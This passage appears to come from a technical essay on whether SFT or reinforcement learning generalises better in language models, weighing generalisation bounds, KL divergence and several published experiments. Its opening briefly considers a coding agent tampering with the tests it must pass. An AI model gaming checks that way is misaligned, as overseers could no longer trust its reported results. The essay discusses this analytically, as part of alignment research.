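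If a program can check whether a coding agent tampered with the tests it was supposed to pass, the same theorem gives an upper bound on how often the agent will tamper with them on new tasks from the same source. This is only modestly useful for alignment, because the bound would still be far too loose for failures that must be rare.

### Whether SFT needs larger updates

Morris and colleagues also trained their small adapters with SFT, using the same model and mathematical word problems. Training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning and to 83% with SFT. With 120 parameters, accuracy reached 95% and 84% respectively. SFT worked best when it trained at least a million parameters. The team averaged results over three random seeds and tried seven learning rates for each update size, so a poor choice of learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

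They attribute this to the amount of information in the training signal. In reinforcement learning, the model generates $k$ answers to a prompt and receives a reward of 0 or 1 for each. The answers contain nothing new about the task, so the useful information is at most $k$ bits per prompt. In SFT, the model is trained on a written solution with no indication of which features matter. Training therefore treats the wording and the reasoning as equally important, and a small adapter lacks the capacity to store both.

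This argument puts an upper limit on how much information the rewards can convey, but it doesn't show how much an SFT model must store. With 7,500 problems, four answers to each and three passes through the data, the rewards could convey up to 90,000 bits. The 13 numbers in the update hold only 208 bits, so the limit can't explain why such a small update is enough. Showing that SFT must store more would require a lower bound on the size of any SFT update that reaches the same accuracy, and nobody has proved one.

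The two methods are also closer than the argument suggests. If the reward $R$ is 0 or 1 and the model $\pi$ solves the prompt $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y|x)\big]=p(x)\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\ln\pi(y|x)\,\big|\,R(y)=1\big].$$

The right-hand side is the success rate times the direction in which SFT would move the model if it trained on the model's own correct answers. This simple form of reinforcement learning therefore differs from SFT mainly in who wrote the answers. GRPO, the algorithm in the experiment, also makes worse-than-average answers less likely. Morris and colleagues assume that the SFT solutions are the model's own correct answers to simplify their derivation. They add that the results may change if SFT uses the model's outputs.

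The distillation experiment by Zhu and colleagues provides similar evidence. Distillation did better than direct reinforcement learning with the same small adapter, although feedback on every token carries far more information than one reward per answer. If too much information were a problem for a small adapter, distillation should have done worse. The student had written its own answers, so the source of the training text may matter more than whether the signal is a reward.

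The evidence for this is indirect, because the teacher had learned by reinforcement learning and the adapter had 3,984 numbers rather than 13. A cleaner experiment would train the same 13 numbers separately on the dataset's solutions, a teacher's solutions and the model's own correct solutions, and also with rewards. If training on the model's own solutions closed most of the gap, then who wrote the text would explain most of it.

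The measured difference between fine-tuning stages survives, but only for small updates and mathematical problems. This is mostly a difference in learning rather than in generalisation, since Morris and colleagues report that SFT models of this size barely beat the base model on their training problems. The simple bound subtracts about 10 points, so even a training accuracy of 83% for SFT would guarantee only 73% on new problems, which is below the baseline.

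We can conclude little about alignment from this result. Developers often teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by SFT on example answers, and this experiment gives no evidence that such refusals are less reliable on new prompts than refusals learned from rewards.

### The looser bounds of the chat models

In the token-level results of Lotfi and colleagues, fine-tuning for dialogue seems to make generalisation worse. They computed bounds in bits per token, where lower is better, for the base and chat versions of LLaMA2 on text from Amber.

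| Model | 2 bits per weight | 3 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
| 7B chat | 4.54 | 4.65 | 4.83 |
| 13B base | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| 13B chat | 4.77 | 5.06 | 5.27 |
| 70B base | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |
| 70B chat | 6.40 | 7.08 | 7.68 |

The chat version has the higher bound in all nine pairs, by 0.25 to 0.35 bits. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that dialogue fine-tuning "hurts their generalization performance on next token prediction".

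A bound can rise because the model fits the text less well or because its description is longer. The bounds on the error rate help separate these causes because they involve no smoothing. At 2 bits per weight, the chat model's bound is about 1.6 points higher than the base model's at 7B and 2.0 points higher at 70B. The penalties for description length are roughly 6.4 points at 7B and 20 points at 70B. For length alone to explain these differences, the chat model's file would have to be about 55% larger than the base model's at 7B and about 21% larger at 70B. But both versions have the same number of weights at the same precision, so their files should be almost the same size.

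The bound adds nearly the same penalty to both versions, so the difference must come almost entirely from the training loss, which here means the loss on a sample of Amber text. The chat models predict this text less well, but the comparison doesn't show that they have a larger generalisation gap.

The higher loss is a real finding that does not depend on the bound. A rise of 0.26 bits per token means that the geometric mean of the probability given to the actual next token falls by about 16%. This is expected, because Amber consists of web pages, scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and code, while Meta trained the chat models to answer a user. A model that has learned to reply to a question will be worse at predicting how a web page continues after a question.

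Meta used both SFT and RLHF for the chat models, so we can't tell from the result which stage raised the loss. The result also doesn't show whether the models' helpfulness or refusals carry over to new requests. A bound relevant to that question would need a sample of requests and a measure of good answers.

### Whether RL generalises and SFT memorises

The best-known experiment on this question, in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), doesn't involve a bound. It started with some SFT on an 11-billion-weight Llama model that accepts text and images, then continued from the same checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation.

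One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, navigating city streets, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and was then tested on "left" and "right". Each prompt included the current rule. Two further tests kept the rules but changed the images, from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities.

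| Change in the test | Starting checkpoint (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After more SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Direction words, text only | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Direction words, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Colour of the suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

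Reinforcement learning improved every score and further SFT lowered every score. This result survives for these tasks, but "memorises" is too strong a word for it. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as reproducing near-exact copies of training examples, which these tests don't measure. The SFT model's accuracy of 1.3% is far worse than choosing at random among a few directions. It probably kept using the direction words from training despite the new instructions, rather than losing its ability to reason about space.

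The advantage of reinforcement learning also depended on repeated feedback and a moderate amount of SFT beforehand. After each answer, the model received feedback from a verifier on whether it was right and could try again. For the same amount of computation, accuracy on the new card values rose by 5.99 points with ten rounds of verification and by 0.48 with one. Without any SFT, reinforcement learning failed because the original model didn't follow instructions well enough to earn rewards. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore performance on the new rule.

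Results are less favourable when the task changes more. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 open models trained with reinforcement learning with the same models before that training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains of the training data and fell by 3.19 points in other domains.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Accuracy outside the training domains fell for 12 of the 18 models, and three of them lost between 23 and 28 points each. Without those three, the models would have gained about 1.3 points on average. Eight models got worse even within their training domains. Since the models also differed in their data, algorithms and starting points, this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

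Hu and colleagues therefore trained three models themselves from the same starting model, which had 1.5 billion weights. They trained one on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-intensive subjects such as medicine and law, using 40,000 problems for each. None improved significantly overall outside its own domain. The mathematics model got better at programming but worse on the knowledge questions. When they repeated the mathematics training with a Llama model, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and a statistically significant 1.4 points elsewhere, so the starting model matters too.

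Zhu and colleagues found much better transfer from mathematics to general knowledge, but part of this may come from the answer format. Their checker accepted a general-knowledge answer only if the model put it in a box, as in the mathematics tasks, so a model could gain points in both domains by learning to box its answers.

Hu and colleagues show that reinforcement learning doesn't reliably generalise to unfamiliar kinds of problem. They didn't compare it with SFT, and their results don't contradict those of Chu and colleagues. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, accepts that SFT usually generalises less well but tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. It also cites evidence that SFT on answers distilled from another model sometimes matches or beats reinforcement learning, especially for small models. Part of the apparent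 difference between the two stages may therefore come from the choice of data.

The rule changes are the most relevant part of this evidence for alignment, because an assistant should follow its current instructions even if they differ from those in training. But results from a card game are weak evidence about an assistant's conduct. The effects of SFT can also spread far beyond its examples. Training on insecure code changed a model's answers to unrelated questions, and a developer who expected SFT only to memorise would not have looked for that.

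### Staying close to the reference policy

Developers often hope that a model will keep its earlier abilities and good behaviour if fine-tuning doesn't move it far from the reference policy. Morris and colleagues cite *RL's Razor*, a 2025 paper by Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, for the finding that models forget less when trained with reinforcement learning than with SFT. According to that paper, this is because reinforcement learning tends to find solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task.

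A calculation shows why this is plausible. If the reference model solves a problem 76% of the time, the closest policy that always solves it keeps the reference model's correct answers in their original proportions and drops the wrong ones. Its divergence from the reference model is $\ln(1/0.76)$, or 0.27 nats. A policy that always writes one particular textbook solution has a divergence of 50 nats if the reference model gave that exact text a probability of $e^{-50}$. SFT on a single written solution pushes the model towards the textbook policy. Reinforcement learning reinforces answers that the model already gives, so it can stop much closer to the reference model, though this is not guaranteed.

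A small divergence limits how much behaviour can change on the prompts where the developer measures that divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence on a prompt is $K$ nats, the probability of any kind of answer to that prompt changes by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. At 0.02 nats, the probability of a harmful answer can rise from 1% to at most 11%.

The weights can still change a great deal when the divergence is zero on every prompt. For example, if two successive layers are separated by a step that sets negative values to zero, we can multiply the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and divide the second layer's weights by 10 without changing the network's answers. The change in weights matters because models with identical answers can respond differently to further training.

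Behaviour on other prompts can change just as freely. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability $\sigma(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $x_1=1$ for every prompt, and $x_2=0$ for every training prompt. With $w_1=-7$ and $w_2=0$, the probability is 0.1% for every prompt. Raising $w_2$ to 14 leaves the model's behaviour on the training prompts unchanged, so the divergence there is zero, but it raises the probability of a harmful answer to 99.9% on prompts with $x_2=1$.

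Ordinary gradient descent would not make this change, because $w_2$ does not affect the training loss and so its gradient is zero. But a language model uses most of the same weights for different prompts, so fine-tuning on some prompts can change its behaviour on others.

A small average divergence can also hide a large change on rare prompts. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 99% on one prompt in 10,000, the divergence on that prompt can be as low as 4.5 nats, which adds only 0.00045 nats to the average.

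The claim that reinforcement learning forgets less therefore depends on experiments, and Hu and colleagues found that models trained with it can still lose accuracy outside the training domains. They did not report how far each model had moved from its starting policy, so these losses don't test the explanation based on KL divergence. An explicit KL penalty isn't necessary for the good results. Zhu and colleagues trained their teachers without one, as did Morris and colleagues in their experiments on word problems.

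A developer who wants to preserve refusals should measure the divergence on requests the model ought to refuse, even if the fine-tuning task never includes them. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the refusal rate can change on those requests. With enough fresh examples, an ordinary held-out test extends the result to new requests from the same source.
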